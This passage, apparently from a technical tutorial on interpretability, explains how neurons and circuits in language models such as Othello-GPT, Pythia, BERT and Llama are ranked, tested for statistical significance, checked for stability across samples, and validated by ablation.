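Gurnee and colleagues compared most of these scores on language models. They used each score to select one to eight neurons, trained a new probe on only those neurons, and measured the probe's F1-score on new text. The table gives averages over all their models and properties, using the best layer for each. "Exact search" means searching for the best set of neurons instead of ranking neurons one by one.

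| How the neurons were chosen | F1 with 1 neuron | F1 with 8 neurons | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.573 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Weights of an L1 probe | 0.818 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Exact search | 0.831 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

For a single neuron, the difference of means did as well as any other method and took a fraction of the time. L1 weights did worst of the real methods for one neuron and best for eight, probably because a probe avoids redundant neurons. Exact search should always do at least as well as the other methods, but it had a 60-second limit, which it often reached when searching for larger sets.

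However, the comparison favours the difference of means. To save time, Gurnee and colleagues applied the other methods only to the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest difference of means, or the top 50 for exact search. The 1,024 neurons are half of a layer in their smallest model but one in 16 in the largest. A neuron like the 0-1-2 example would never reach the mutual information test. The table therefore shows that slower scores add little when ranking neurons already selected by difference of means, not how many good neurons that selection missed.

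### Sparse probing

A ranking of single neurons does not show whether one neuron is enough to detect the property. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with sparse probes, linear probes that can use at most k neurons. Trying every set of k neurons is impractical for all but the smallest k, since a layer of Othello-GPT, with 2,048 neurons, has about 1.4 billion possible sets of three. Their main method trains a probe on many neurons, keeps those with the largest weights, retrains on only those, and repeats with smaller and smaller k, from 256 down to 1.

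The result is a curve of F1-score against k. If the score is 0.95 with one neuron and 0.96 with 256, a single neuron carries nearly all the information that a linear probe can extract. If it is 0.6 with one neuron and rises to 0.95 at k = 32, the model represents the property with a group of neurons.

A climbing curve may mean that the property is in superposition, spread over neurons that each respond to many unrelated things, or that it combines simpler properties that each have their own neuron. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons for particular sports, such as baseball, so a probe for "athlete" could need several neurons because it has to combine the sports. They could recognise this case because only one of the sport neurons is active for each athlete. An intersection is harder to recognise because its neurons are active together, as neurons in superposition are. For example, a model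 might represent "living female soccer player" with one neuron for each of the three parts.

They applied the method to seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and tested over 100 properties in ten categories. These included the language of a text, the programming language of a file, parts of speech, and the occupation of a named person.

In the early layers, many neurons almost perfectly separated inputs containing a two-word phrase, such as "social security", from inputs containing only one of the two words. The test covered 21 such phrases. On a much larger sample of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three neurons that respond to "social security" nearly solved the problem, because the other phrases they responded to were rarely the same. The total was almost always higher for "social security"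 than for any other combination of words in the sample.

As a check, they repeated the search on these phrases using random mixtures of neurons instead of individual neurons. The best individual neurons detected the phrases better than the best random mixtures did, which supports the idea that neurons are meaningful units even when they are polysemantic.

In the middle layers they found neurons that seemed to respond to only one thing, such as French text or code in the language Go. They set some of these neurons to zero to see whether the model used them. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing one neuron increased the prediction error on French text by 8% and hardly affected other text. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing a similar neuron increased the error by only 0.2%. The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, so each one probably matters less. They could not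 prove that a neuron responds to only one thing, because it might also respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. The French neuron also fires on French names in English text.

Larger models needed fewer neurons per property on average, but not for every property. Some properties, such as facts about people, had a dedicated neuron only in the larger models. Models of every size represented parts of speech and two-word phrases in much the same way. Some simple properties, such as whether a word is in capitals, were spread over more neurons in larger models. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a larger model has room for separate neurons for the different reasons a word might be in capitals, such as abbreviation and shouting.

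The method also failed to find a neuron for falsehood. Small sets of neurons did poorly at separating true statements of fact from false ones, and a probe needed about 1,024 neurons to reach 90% accuracy. The researchers suspect that this probe had learned to recognise surprising sentences instead of false ones. The method did find neurons that tracked a person's gender, their occupation and whether they were alive. But removing any one of these neurons barely reduced the model's accuracy at classifying people by those properties. The neurons may only respond to information that the model computed earlier, or other neurons may do the same job.

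Sparse probing is meant to find the smallest set of neurons that predicts a property, so it tends to leave out neurons that duplicate one already chosen. To find the duplicates, researchers have to remove the chosen neurons and run the search again.

### A good probe can hide a bad ranking

Researchers often test a ranking by training a probe on its top neurons, as Gurnee and colleagues did. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) object that if a probe both produces and tests the ranking, a good result may come from the probe and not from the ranking.

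They separated the two using a multilingual version of BERT and grammatical properties such as tense, number and gender. Their "neurons" are the 768 numbers that represent a word after a given layer, which are coordinates of the residual stream and not hidden units of an MLP. They compared three rankings:

- Linear, which uses the weights of a linear probe.
- Gaussian, which assumes that activations follow a normal distribution and repeatedly adds the neuron that most improves a classifier built on that assumption.
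- Probeless, which uses differences of means and trains no probe. With more than two classes, it adds up the absolute differences over all pairs of classes.

They then gave each ranking to both the linear and the Gaussian probe. They also tried each ranking in reverse, with the supposedly worst neurons first, and one random order. They did this for 156 combinations of language, property and layer.

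In almost half of the combinations, the rankings beat the random order and the random order beat the reversed rankings, as expected. In the rest, the choice of probe mattered more than the choice of neurons. Sometimes the Gaussian probe did better with random or even reversed neurons than the linear probe did with its best neurons. In other cases the Gaussian probe failed, often because the activations were not normally distributed, and the linear probe did better with random or reversed neurons.

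Part of the Gaussian probe's success came from memorisation. Antverg and Belinkov measured this by giving each word an arbitrary label and testing whether a probe could learn the labels. A probe that can do so may score well on grammar just by remembering which words are, for example, pronouns. Above a certain number of neurons, the gap between accuracy on grammar and on arbitrary labels was larger for the linear probe than for the Gaussian probe in every combination.

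Comparing two rankings fairly therefore requires testing both with the same probe. With the linear probe, the Gaussian ranking did better than the probe's own linear ranking for small sets of neurons, and worse for larger ones.

### Information that a probe can read but the model may not use

Antverg and Belinkov also object that top-ranked neurons can contain information the model never uses. To test this, they changed these neurons and observed which words the model predicted.

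Setting neurons to zero was not very useful. In most cases they could zero about 400 of the 768 coordinates in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the output. When they zeroed more, the model began to predict common words or punctuation, whichever ranking they used. They got clearer results by shifting each neuron towards its average value for a different label:

new aⱼ = aⱼ + αⱼ × (mean of neuron j for the new label − mean of neuron j for the old label)

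The multiplier αⱼ is 8 for the top neuron and shrinks to 0 for the lowest-ranked one. The measure is the share of predictions in which the word kept its root but changed its grammatical form, for example from "makes" to "made". The table gives this share at the point where changing more neurons stopped helping, with the number of neurons changed in brackets.

| Property and layer | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
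|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |

For Spanish gender, zeroing the same 50 Probeless neurons never produced the intended change. Overall, Probeless usually changed the grammar more often than the other rankings and needed fewer neurons, although it had done worse than them in most of the probing tests. The Gaussian ranking, which had been best for small sets of neurons, was usually the worst. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, Linear did about as well as Probeless.

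This experiment is stronger evidence for the general objection than for Probeless. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to its difference of means, and Probeless picks the neurons with the largest differences, so it changes the model most. This could explain some of its advantage. Antverg and Belinkov also found that it caused more unintended changes than the other rankings. A multiplier of 8 moves the top neuron far beyond its average for the new label, so the later layers may receive values that rarely or never occurred in training.

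### Do the methods find the same neurons?

If several methods with different weaknesses choose the same neurons, that is some reason to trust the choice. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared six methods by how well their choices agreed. The six were the Probeless and Gaussian rankings, the weights of probes with L1, L2 and elastic net penalties, and a score called intersection over union (IoU). IoU is the number of correct firings divided by the number of inputs on which the neuron fires or the property is present. In the earlier example it is 980 / 1,000 = 0.98. At a given threshold, IoU always ranks neurons in the same order as the F1-score.

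They studied BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R and again used the 768 coordinates of each layer's output. They first confirmed that probe accuracy is a weak test. For parts of speech in BERT, a probe on 100 random neurons was 92% accurate, the same as a probe on the top 30 Probeless neurons. A probe on the top 100 reached only 96%.

They then measured how much the methods' top neurons overlapped. For the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons, they divided the number of neurons that two methods' lists share by the number that appear in either. The table gives the average overlap for parts of speech in BERT.

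| Method | Average overlap with the other methods |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 |
| Elastic net weights | 0.258 |
| L1 weights | 0.240 |
| L2 weights | 0.177 |
| IoU | 0.156 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 |
| Random order | 0.021 |

Only the best pairs of methods shared over 60% of their top neurons, although Fan and colleagues summarise this as a result for the methods in general. Probeless and the elastic net overlapped by 66% in the first layer, and L1 and the elastic net by up to 64%. L2 weights never overlapped by more than 29% with another method, and Probeless and IoU, which both work directly from activations, overlapped by at most 30%. Agreement on the last layer was lower for some methods, including L1 and the elastic net. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the last layer's neurons being highly correlated, which makes it somewhat arbitrary which of them a penalised probe keeps.

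Agreement among the methods is weaker evidence than it looks. The elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties, so its agreement with L1 is partly built in. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could outvote a better one that finds different neurons. All six methods also use the same activations and labels. If the labels are confounded, as when a move to e3 is usually illegal because the square is occupied, every method can select the same wrong neurons. None of the methods tests whether the model uses the selected neurons.

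### Combining gradients with a significance test in Llama 3

One way to deal with this last problem is to measure influence on the output before looking for a relation to the label. Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025), in *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, did this for grammar in Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers with 14,336 hidden units each. They used unfinished sentences whose next word was clearly a noun, verb, adjective or adverb.

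1. For each sentence, they scored every neuron with integrated gradients, using zero as the starting value, and kept the top 5% in each layer.
2. In each layer, they found the 100 neurons that appeared most often in these lists for each of the four word classes. Some neurons appeared for more than one class.
3. For each of these neurons, they counted how many sentences of each class it had appeared in, and compared the counts with what they would expect if the neuron had no preference.

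The comparison uses Pearson's chi-squared statistic, where O is an observed count and E an expected one:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

For example, the 2,400 sentences they used for this step contained 1,000 nouns, 1,000 verbs, 250 adjectives and 150 adverbs. A neuron that appeared in 240 of them with no preference for a word class should appear for about 100 nouns, 100 verbs, 25 adjectives and 15 adverbs. If the actual counts were 130, 70, 25 and 15, then χ² = 9 + 9 + 0 + 0 = 18. With four classes, any value above 7.8 has a p-value below 0.05, so they would keep this neuron. They kept 5,228 of 6,623 candidates, about 1.1% of all the neurons in these layers. With thousands of tests, a threshold of 0.05 will let some neurons through by chance.

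They then disabled all 5,228 neurons at once and checked how often the model's next word changed to a different class. As a control, they disabled the same number of random neurons in each layer.

| Class of the next word | Selected neurons disabled | Random neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 22.3% | 4.9% |
| Verb | 46.3% | 4.5% |
| Adjective | 59.2% | 4.1% |
| Adverb | 37% | 0.85% |

The selected neurons affect the output, but this does not show that they specialise in grammar. Step 1 chooses neurons with a large influence on the predicted word, so disabling them can change that word, and with it the word class, whatever the neurons represent. A better control would be to disable equally influential neurons that failed the chi-squared test, or to check whether disabling the "verb" neurons affects verbs more than nouns.

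Saki Norouzi and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the class of the next word from which of the selected neurons were in the top 5% for a new sentence. A classifier using only the 97 selected neurons in the last layer was right 91% of the time, compared with about 42% for always guessing one of the two most common classes. But the top 5% is chosen using integrated gradients of the probability of the class that the model predicts, so the classifier's input already depends on the answer it has to predict. A classifier trained on the activations alone would be a fairer test of whether the neurons' activity tracks grammar. Norouzi and colleagues also scored only one of the two values that each Llama neuron multiplies together, so their list is not directly comparable with one based on the full product, such as the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement.

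## How far to trust a ranking

Every ranking puts some neuron at the top, even if no neuron is related to the property being studied. A fixed threshold can also let neurons through by chance. Saki Norouzi and colleagues tested 6,623 candidate neurons at the 5% level, so about 331 would have passed even if none of them had a preference for any word class. To judge a ranking, we need to know how many of its entries could be there by chance, and how much the list would change if someone repeated the work on new data.

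### Testing 16,384 neurons at once

A p-value is the probability of a score at least as extreme as the observed one if the neuron is unrelated to the property. If we test all 16,384 neurons of Othello-GPT at the 5% level and none is related, we should expect about 819 false positives.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05 / 16,384, or about 3 in a million. The chance that at least one unrelated neuron passes is then at most 5%, no matter how the neurons are correlated. In a large sample, a neuron needs a t-statistic of about 4.7 to pass, compared with 1.96 for a single test.

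Researchers rarely test only one property. Each of the 64 squares can be mine, yours or empty, which makes 192 properties and about 3.1 million tests. At the 5% level, chance alone would produce about 157,000 false positives. The Bonferroni threshold falls to a p-value of 1.6 in 100 million, which requires a t-statistic of about 5.7. The noisy neuron in the earlier example, with a t of 5, passes if we test one property and fails if we test all 192. A full count of tests also includes the layers, scores and thresholds that a researcher tried but did not report.

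### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, so it discards many neurons that are related to the property. A screen can usually tolerate a few false positives because later experiments will catch them. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the selected neurons.

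1. Compute a p-value for each of the m tests and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. Choose an acceptable false discovery rate q, such as 0.05.
3. Compare the p-value at each rank k with k × q / m.
4. Find the largest k at which the p-value is no greater than this limit.
5. Select every test from rank 1 to rank k.

The table applies this to ten invented p-values with q = 0.05.

| Rank k | p-value | Limit k × 0.05 / 10 | Within the limit? | Selected? |
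|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.015 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.020 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.025 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.060 | 0.035 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.200 | 0.040 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.045 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.050 | No | No |

The test at rank 4 is over its own limit, but the procedure selects it because rank 5 is within its limit. Bonferroni would select only the top two, and an uncorrected 5% threshold would select six.

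Suppose 1,000 of Othello-GPT's neurons track a property so well that their p-values are close to zero, and the other 15,384 are unrelated to it. An uncorrected threshold would add about 769 false positives, which would make up 43% of the list. Benjamini-Hochberg would add about 49, just under 5% of its list.

The guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways. A stricter version, valid for any correlation, divides q by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, or about 10.3 for 16,384 tests. Either way, the guarantee applies to the whole list, so a researcher who keeps only the neurons that look interpretable can no longer rely on it.

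### Positions from the same game

The t-statistic formula assumes that each position is an independent observation. Positions from the same Othello game are not independent, because each move adds one disc and flips a few others, leaving most of the board unchanged. No move can flip a disc in a corner, so once a label such as "a1 is black" becomes true, it stays true for the rest of the game.

Suppose we take 20 positions from each of 100 games, and the label is the same for all 20 positions in a game. If the neuron's activations at two positions in the same game have a correlation of 0.3, beyond what the label explains, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

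1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3 = 6.7

The 2,000 positions are then worth about 300 independent ones, and a t-statistic of 5 should have been about 1.9.

The cluster bootstrap handles this by resampling whole games:

1. Record the activations and labels at every sampled position, along with the game each came from.
2. Draw 100 games at random with replacement. If a game comes up twice, include all its positions twice.
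3. Recompute every neuron's score and the ranking.
4. Repeat about 1,000 times.
5. For each neuron, report the range that covers the middle 95% of its scores and how often it reached the top k.

A simpler option is to use only one position per game, since a program can generate as many random games as a study needs. But very early positions still repeat across games. Othello has four opening moves and three replies to each, so Othello-GPT's activations after two moves can take only 12 different values, however many games we generate.

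The same reasoning applies to held-out test data. If position 20 of a game helps to choose the neurons and position 21 of the same game tests them, the test almost repeats the selection. Researchers should therefore split the data by game.

### Shuffled labels and untrained networks

Instead of relying on a formula, we can measure what chance produces by breaking the link between activations and labels and running the whole analysis again. This is a permutation test. For Othello positions sampled at the same move numbers in every game, it works like this:

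1. Leave the activations as they are, but give each game the label sequence of another game chosen at random.
2. Recompute the score of every neuron and record the highest.
3. Repeat 1,000 times.
4. Keep the neurons whose real score is higher than 95% of the recorded maxima.

Using the maximum corrects for the number of neurons and accounts for their correlations. It also takes much less computation than estimating a separate p-value for each neuron by shuffling. With separate p-values, 1,000 shuffles cannot give a value below about 0.001, and reaching the Bonferroni threshold for 16,384 neurons would take over 300,000 shuffles.

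Swapping whole label sequences between games keeps each label at its original move number. This matters for the "clock" neurons described earlier, which mostly follow the move number. A clock neuron tracks "a1 is empty" fairly well because corners fill late. If we shuffled the labels of individual positions, its real score would far exceed its shuffled scores. When we swap the labels of whole games, its shuffled scores are about as high as its real score, so it doesn't pass.

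An untrained network is a useful control here, as it is for probes. In *The Tangled Web They Weave*, Bleher (2026) trained networks of about a dozen neurons to sort points in the plane into four quadrants. He suppressed groups of neurons and tested, with a Bonferroni correction, whether the activity of each other neuron changed by more than a set margin. The test found up to 365 linked groups of neurons in trained networks, and at most 23 in networks he had designed by hand for the same task. However, randomly initialised networks gave similar numbers to the trained ones. For one of the two architectures, five of the 12 results from untrained networks were larger than the trained network's result for the same quadrant. A significant result may therefore reflect the network's architecture rather than anything it learned.

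### Selected neurons score worse on fresh data

A neuron reaches the top of a ranking partly because it tracks the property and partly because chance raised its score in that sample. Only the part of the score that comes from tracking the property carries over to fresh data.

Suppose no neuron in Othello-GPT is related to a property, and each difference of means has a standard error of 0.04. The largest of the 16,384 differences will typically be about 4.1 standard errors, or 0.16, in size. The expected difference for that same neuron on new games is zero.

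If some neurons do track the property, their scores shrink without vanishing. Suppose the true differences follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation τ, and the standard error is σ. The difference to expect on fresh data is

observed difference × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If τ and σ are both 0.04, a neuron with an observed difference of 0.16 should have a difference of about 0.08 on new data. With 16 times as many independent positions, σ falls to 0.01 and the expected difference is 0.15. The usual way to avoid overestimating the difference is to select neurons on some of the games and report their scores on the rest.

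More data reduces this problem, but it also raises the t-statistics of poor detectors, and correcting for the number of tests doesn't prevent that. With a million independent positions in each class, a difference of 0.01 standard deviations passes the Bonferroni threshold for the 3.1 million tests. Researchers can avoid such results by choosing the smallest effect worth reporting and testing against that instead of zero, as the AtP* diagnostic does when it tests whether a neuron's effect could be as large as θ.

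### A patching score is also an estimate

Patching one component on one pair of inputs gives an exact result for that pair. To estimate how much the component matters for a task, researchers average over a sample of pairs, and a different sample would give a different average. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the choice of sample matters. They studied connections between attention heads and MLP blocks rather than neurons.

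When every connection of GPT-2 small was patched exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across inputs was typically about half the mean effect. With edge attribution patching, the gradient-based estimate described earlier, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Averaging reduces this noise. With 100 pairs, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. But each connection is either included in a circuit or left out, so small errors still matter near the cutoff. If two connections had true effects of 0.100 and 0.098, that standard error would rank them in the wrong order about 39% of the time.

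Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search, mainly with EAP-IG, on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, subject-verb agreement and year completion. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in either circuit, the same measure Fan and colleagues used for lists of neurons. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

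| What changed between searches | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs resampled with replacement | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets from the same broad distribution | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

An overlap of 0.561 means that two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their connections. The rows are not fully comparable, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the agreement sentences. The Llama circuits were less stable than the GPT-2 small circuits, and instruction tuning made little difference.

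Changing the settings had a larger effect. In the instruction-tuned Llama, two searches on year completion that differed in how they averaged the scores and what they patched in found circuits of 10 and 28 connections that shared only three, an overlap of 0.086. The circuits for IOI also overlapped little, but they had only 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so we can't tell from them whether accurate circuits would overlap.

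Méloux and colleagues suggest resampling the inputs at least 100 times and calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8, a threshold they describe as tentative. The average in their own resampling experiment is well below 0.8.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced part of the instability to EAP-IG's formula. Where EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient, their method, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step:

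score = Σ (gradient at step k) × (activation at step k + 1 − activation at step k)

Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays at 1, while the gradient is 0 in the first step and 4 in the second. EAP-IG gives a score of 1 × (0 + 4) / 2 = 2. CEAP gives 0 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 0, because the activation stops changing before it can affect the output. Wu and colleagues proved that CEAP, unlike EAP-IG, always ranks branches by the size of their patching effects when the output is a sum of separate branches.

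To test CEAP, they drew four samples of 1,000 inputs from a pool of about 10,000 for each task and compared the resulting circuits. They used two sizes of GPT-2 and two of Pythia, on the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. The CEAP circuits overlapped with one another as much as the EAP-IG circuits did, and sometimes more, with similar faithfulness. Better scoring therefore removes only some of the instability.

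### A ranking depends on the mix of inputs

Larger samples cannot fix instability that comes from the model using different components for different inputs. Wu and colleagues found a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences. The circuits overlapped substantially within each of two groups of sentence patterns, but there was almost no overlap between the groups. Circuits also depended on the sentence pattern in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks. In one case, they patched a circuit from one sentence to make plural verbs more likely in another, but the model favoured singular verbs.

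This seems to conflict with the overlap of about 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues found after paraphrasing. One possible reason is that they averaged the scores over a whole dataset before choosing a circuit, which could produce a similar mixture each time.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether sparse models, trained to have few nonzero weights, use a single circuit for all patterns. On one of two coding tasks, circuits for different patterns overlapped more as the models became sparser. But overlap between circuits for different tasks increased by a similar amount, so the models may have been reusing the same few components for everything.

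Sun (2025) found a similar dependence in arithmetic in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*. He divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand, from one to eight, and ranked the connections of Gemma 2 2B separately for each type. When he grouped types whose rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6, he found about five groups, including one for problems with a longer first number and another for problems with a longer second number. Swapping the lengths could change the model's accuracy by more than 20 percentage points. With a cutoff of 0.4, all 64 types formed one group, so the rankings had a good deal in common.

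In Othello-GPT, a ranking computed from a sample of mostly late positions may not hold for the opening, so it helps to rank neurons separately for early, middle and late positions before averaging.

Faithfulness scores can also vary between inputs because calculating each one involves dividing by the full model's effect on that input, which may be close to zero. Patching scores on pairs with a small gap have the same weakness. Wu and colleagues found that most of the extreme values came from inputs with tiny effects, and they consider this variation largely harmless.

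### Different circuits can do the same job

When two searches find different circuits, the model might be using two mechanisms, or each search might have found a different part of one redundant mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this on a copying task. The model sees a sequence like A B C D, then some unrelated tokens, then A B C, and has to predict D. They built the sequences from words in four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a control set with a natural mixture.

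The experiments used five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters and repeated each search on three independent samples, giving 75 circuits. The search method, ACDC, goes through the connections between components and removes those that barely affect the model's predictions.

Repeated searches on the same band found different circuits, which overlapped only slightly more than circuits from different bands. In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 within a band and 0.366 between bands. Only 21 to 27% of the connections appeared in all three searches on the same band. Even so, circuits had between 99.0% and 101.7% of their original accuracy on test data from another search on the same band.

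To test whether the connections found in only one band were specialised for it, Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the connections shared by all conditions and measured accuracy on every band. The added connections raised accuracy on the other bands 81 to 97% as much as on their own. The difference was statistically significant in every model, but it was only 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points of accuracy and was no longer significant with mean ablation. Judging by the small p-values alone would have greatly overstated the specialisation.

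The researchers also checked that their method could detect real specialisation by training six small transformers to copy a token after one cue and recall a memorised answer after another. They confirmed by ablation that the two rules used different components, and the method detected the difference.

Removing an entire circuit reduced accuracy on the copying task to zero or almost zero in all 75 cases, but this does not mean that every connection in it was necessary. In the four larger models, 52 to 79% of the connections were missing from at least one other circuit that worked just as well. The study did not test individual neurons, but a search that returns 200 neurons may similarly have found only one of several sets that are enough for the behaviour. This is another reason to be careful about calling them "the" neurons for that behaviour.

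Repeating the search helps identify the dependable part of the list. Keeping only the connections that appeared in all five conditions was too strict, and in the largest model they kept only 14% of the whole circuit's accuracy. In the four larger models, adding the connections that appeared in three or four conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the all-five set and the whole circuit.

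The evaluation must also keep only what the search selected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues kept every outgoing connection of any component in the shared set, the extra connections raised accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points and made an incomplete circuit look nearly complete.

### Testing a circuit against a null hypothesis

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned three common claims about circuits into statistical tests, each with a null hypothesis that would be true of an ideal circuit.

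- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the full model are about equally likely to score higher on a random input. With the tolerance they used, the circuit should win between 40 and 60% of the time.
- **Independence:** After researchers remove the circuit, the remaining model's score on an input is unrelated to the full model's score. They check this with a permutation test.
- **Minimality:** Removing any connection from the circuit changes the score more than at least 90% of a set of control removals. For each control, they add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its new connections. A Bonferroni correction accounts for the number of connections tested.

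They applied the tests to two small transformers whose circuits are known because a program compiled the algorithm into the weights, and to four circuits that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in Python documentation) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
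| IOI | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year completion | Fail | Fail | Fail |

A circuit passes when the test does not reject the null hypothesis, which can happen because there are too few inputs. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real defect, so the failures are more informative than the passes. Among the circuits that failed the minimality test, they could remove about half the connections of the year-completion circuit and about 20% of the IOI circuit without much effect on faithfulness.

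A less demanding test reverses the burden of proof by taking as its null hypothesis that the circuit beats fewer than 90% of random circuits on faithfulness. With 100 random circuits, the proposed one must beat at least 96 to pass at the 5% level. The IOI and year-completion circuits failed all the stricter tests, but they are far from arbitrary, since they were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections.

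Measuring the damage from removing a circuit was less reliable. When Shi and colleagues removed the IOI or year-completion circuit by replacing its activations with values from matched inputs, they did more damage than when they replaced the entire model's activations in the same way. This did not happen with zero ablation.

### A null distribution for a neuron's selectivity

For single neurons, Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, derived a test that needs no shuffling. They wanted neurons that respond to one concept and little else. Their test has four steps:

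1. Compute the mutual information between every neuron and every concept.
2. For each neuron and concept, find the share r of neurons whose mutual information with that concept is at least as high. The neuron's surprisal is −log r.
3. Divide its surprisal for one concept by the sum of its surprisals for all C concepts. This is its selectivity, s.
4. Under the null hypothesis that no neuron prefers any concept, the probability of a selectivity of at least s is (1 − s)^(C − 1).

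They multiply the smaller of r and this probability by 2NC, a Bonferroni correction for two tests on each neuron-concept pair, where N is the number of neurons and C the number of concepts.

In practice only selectivity can produce a significant result. Some neuron has to rank first for each concept, so ranking first is never evidence by itself. The best neuron for a concept has r = 1/N, and multiplying by 2NC gives 2C, which is always above 1.

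Knauer and Rodner applied the test to TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables, using hospital emergency records with diagnostic codes as the concepts. They treated each of the 192 embedding coordinates after each of the 12 layers as a neuron. For each of four prediction tasks, they picked the neuron-concept pair with the best balance of surprisal and selectivity. Two of the four pairs were significant, with selectivities of 0.73 for congenital malformations and 0.62 for transport accidents. The other two had corrected p-values of 0.89 and 1.00.

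The formula assumes that surprisals are independent across both concepts and neurons. Knauer and Rodner note that layers and related diagnoses violate these assumptions. Othello would too, since a square that is mine can't also be empty. The test also becomes easier to pass as the number of concepts grows. With Othello-GPT's 16,384 neurons and 192 board properties, a selectivity of only 0.10 would give a corrected p-value of about 0.01, although 90% of that neuron's surprisal would come from other properties.

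## Testing the neurons that were chosen

A ranking of neurons can replicate on new samples even if the neurons do not have the effects attributed to them. Testing for those effects requires intervening on the neurons, with inputs that were not used to choose them.

### Predicting where the neuron should matter

Suppose a researcher claims that a neuron in Othello-GPT's last layer detects when a disc on e3 would capture along a particular diagonal, and that it raises the logit of e3. From this claim, we can predict what ablating the neuron should do in several kinds of position.

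| Position or measurement | Predicted effect of ablation | What another result would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| e3 is legal through that diagonal | The logit of e3 falls | The neuron does little here, or other components compensate |
| e3 is legal only through another line | No change | The neuron responds to legal e3 moves in general |
| e3 is empty but illegal | No change | The neuron responds to the empty square |
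| Logits of other moves, in the first kind of position | No change | The neuron has a broader function |

The last three rows are as important as the first, because ablating a neuron that affects everything would also lower the logit of e3.

Direct logit attribution also predicts the size of the effect, as the change in the neuron's activation times the dot product of its output vector with e3's row of the unembedding matrix. Suppose that dot product is 0.5, and the activation is 2.0 when the diagonal capture is available, 0 otherwise, and 0.3 on average over all positions. Mean ablation should then lower the logit by 0.85 when the capture is available and raise it by 0.15 otherwise. The rise comes entirely from the replacement value, because the neuron was inactive in those positions, so zero ablation would not produce it.

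For a last-layer neuron this prediction is almost exact, so a good match mostly confirms that the arithmetic is right. A harder test uses the claim to predict the activation itself. The researcher sets the neuron to 2.0 whenever a program finds the diagonal capture and to 0 otherwise, then compares the model's outputs with the originals. Large differences would show that the neuron's activity carries information that the claim leaves out.

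### Why random neurons are a weak control

Researchers often compare the chosen neurons with the same number of random ones, which is a weak control for neurons chosen by gradient. In an exploratory experiment posted online, a researcher ranked the neurons of the language model Gemma 2 2B by attribution patching score, which is the change in a neuron's activation between two prompts multiplied by the gradient. Patching the top 100 raised the target logit by 11.06, while patching random neurons raised it by 0.05, a reported ratio of 221.

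A commenter objected that sorting by gradient should turn up a small set of neurons with a large effect even if the neurons were random. The researcher replied that the ranking multiplied the gradient by the change in activation between the prompts. Many neurons with large gradients barely changed, and many that changed a lot had tiny gradients. The top neurons also had sharper activation peaks, averaging about 8 standard deviations compared with 4 for all neurons, which made them easier to interpret.

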